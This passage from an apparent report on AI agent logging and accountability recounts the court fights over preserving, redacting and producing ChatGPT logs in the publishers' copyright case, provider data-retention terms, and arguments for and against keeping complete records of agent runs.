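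In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang recounts that in January 2025 she refused to order wholesale preservation of chats and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise those that users wanted deleted. OpenAI pointed to its users' wishes and to privacy laws around the world. On 13 May, after the publishers argued that the volume of deleted chats was significant, she ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later, she declined to reconsider (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025).

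A court order can override a company's promise to delete data, even though its users have no part in the order. OpenAI's general duty to keep deleted chats ended in September 2025. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI claims that it fought the demand and restored users' control over their chats.

The order was broad partly for technical reasons. In their motion for sanctions of 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) quote OpenAI's statement from January 2025 that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to their content. If each log entry had listed the addresses of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, OpenAI could have preserved the conversations that drew on the publishers' websites and deleted many others. A more detailed log could therefore have let OpenAI keep fewer people's data, although this method would have missed conversations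 in which the model reproduced articles from its training.

The parties next disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Andrew Lee, 2026), OpenAI instead proposed in October 2025 to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details.

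In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) told the court that this removal was technically complicated and would take until the end of the month, and that a forced early release would greatly increase the privacy risk. In its appeal of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) argued that the scale of the disclosure was incompatible with the rule that requests for evidence must be proportionate.

District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the appeal on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Lee reports that Stein accepted that users have a sincere interest in privacy but found three safeguards sufficient: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the parties may do with the material.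 Conversations that contained none of the publishers' articles were also relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the originals.

Stein also distinguished the users from people who had been wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages to OpenAI. That reasoning would fit an agent's provenance log less well. The grant applicant submitted her request but did not write the queries, and the people named in the forum thread submitted nothing to the deployer.

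Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the order did not affect customers of OpenAI's business and education products or its API. The law firm Anderson Kill adds that the sample excludes temporary and deleted chats, and that it is unclear how thoroughly identifying details were removed.

### Redactions and missing logs

The parties soon disputed the removal of personal details as well. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions. At a hearing in January, Wang calculated that this averaged more than a thousand redactions per log across 15.4 million logs, and she called the data "unusable". OpenAI, which had described the redactions as "intentionally robust", explained that it had used an AI redaction tool with additional layers. It supplied a version with fewer redactions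 on 22 January.

Privacy and usefulness conflicted directly here, and the first version failed as evidence. OpenAI could reverse the error because it still had the originals. A deployer that redacts data before writing it to the log would have had no originals to restore.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced nearly a tenth of the conversations they had selected. They say it had deleted about 5% of the selected logs while the preservation order was in force and lost another 731,402 to a processing error. They argue that the replacements left the sample with too few of the conversations that matter most for tracing sources, those in which ChatGPT retrieved web pages. If they are right, a count from the sample would understate how often ChatGPT drew on news sites.

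Stored logs were also not always searchable. The publishers say OpenAI compressed chat logs at least 24 times, making tens of billions of them unsearchable. OpenAI had told the court that a search system would be slow and expensive to build. The publishers claim that testimony in April 2026 showed that OpenAI already had tools for such searches, and a separate set of 78 million conversations without identifying details.

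These are one side's claims, and much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs would have shown systematic copying. OpenAI opposed the motion on 14 August. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reports that OpenAI denied violating the preservation order and misrepresenting its ability to search.

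On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang went beyond the first sample and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She did not rule on an earlier request for sanctions.

OpenAI now relies on the logs it resisted producing. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief of 23 October in which the company reports that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. The figure depends on the sample the publishers call skewed, and it would not count close paraphrases. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers were still awaiting a ruling on summary judgment,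 which decides issues without a trial. News coverage since August has not reported a decision on the July motion for sanctions.

In another case, the province of British Columbia and others are suing OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. They argue that OpenAI closed the attacker's account after violent conversations but did not warn the police. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of these private conversations go on the public record. She allowed OpenAI to hide only instructions for making weapons and one person's name. The case also shows that logging can create legal risk for the company that does it, since the plaintiffs' negligence claim rests on what OpenAI had seen in its records.

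### How long providers keep data

Providers usually distinguish between consumers and businesses. OpenAI told the court in May 2026 that, for ChatGPT's consumer chats, it keeps even material designated for deletion for 30 days. According to the publishers' brief, OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for those 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for longer storage.

Retention periods under business terms are shorter and more negotiable. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic kept most API traffic for up to 30 days by default, and Google kept Gemini API traffic for 55 days to detect abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. These terms have exceptions and change often, so a deployer should save a copy of the terms in force with its logs.

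Providers have sometimes kept logs even under "zero" retention. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that providers sometimes had to keep logs briefly for the service to work, and that Google's no-logging option kept them for 72 hours. An agreement with the model's provider also does not bind the other companies an agent contacts. The search engine may keep the applicant's queries, and the funder's web server may keep a record of the visit.

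The provider's retention period matters most to an investigator when the deployer has kept too few records. If the deployer's scaffold failed to save a prompt, the investigator cannot get it from the provider after 30 days, or at any time under zero retention. A deployer that chooses zero retention to protect its users' privacy therefore has to decide whether to keep its own encrypted log, because without one nobody may be able to explain a wrong answer.

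Zero retention protects a company against demands like the publishers', because even a court that orders the company to stop deleting logs cannot recover logs the company never stored. The publishers complain that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs.

### Does accountability require full logs?

Supporters of complete logging could put their argument like this:

1. People harmed by an agent are entitled to know what went wrong and who was responsible.
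2. Nobody can establish this without a record of what the agent read and did.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which runs will cause harm.
4. Therefore, deployers should keep a complete record of every run.

The first premise is widely shared, though people may disagree about how much explanation a missed deadline deserves compared with a wrong medical decision.

The second premise holds for some records more than others. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases are voluntary and so usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, that could show why a prompt injection succeeded. In the grant case, an investigator would have needed the page text and the prompts to confirm the extraction fault, but not the applicant's name, account number or other runs. The premise therefore supports keeping evidence about sources much more strongly than it supports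 keeping everything about users.

The Medicare and grant runs support the third premise, since neither task looked risky. Chan and colleagues argue that the amount of data collected should match the risk of the activity. This is compatible with the premise, because a deployer can know that payments are riskier than questions about deadlines without knowing which question will go wrong.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. They justify having a record available when someone needs it, but they don't establish who should be able to read it or justify keeping it longer than people normally take to complain. Ninety days of encrypted text would have been enough for an applicant who complained in July about a run in May.

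Privacy advocates can reply that this concedes too much. A complete record of what people ask can harm them even if no agent makes a mistake. Employees may stop asking about their rights if they suspect their employer can read the questions. Encryption helps protect the record from thieves and curious staff, but a court can order both holders of a split key to cooperate. On this view, the ChatGPT users in the 20 million sample lost privacy because of a dispute they had no part in, and only deletion would have prevented it.

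One answer is to give the log to the user. The deployer would give the applicant an encrypted copy of her run, store its hash with an outside party and delete its own copy. If she complained, she could supply the record, and the hash would show that she had not altered it. Unless she did so, nobody else could read it. This would resolve most of the privacy objection for the grant agent, but users lose files, and the deployer could no longer search all runs for the same fault.

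User-held logs fail when the person harmed is someone other than the user. A user who tells an agent to defraud people would not hand over the evidence. A user whose agent breaks into a system by accident may never learn of it, and the system's owner would not know whom to ask. The case for a record outside the user's control is therefore much stronger for agents that act on other people's systems than for agents that only answer questions. But an agent that starts out only answering questions can begin acting on those systems during a run, as the Medicare agent did. The deployer should therefore keep its own copy of the log for any run in which the agent meets a refusal or changes something outside its own machine.
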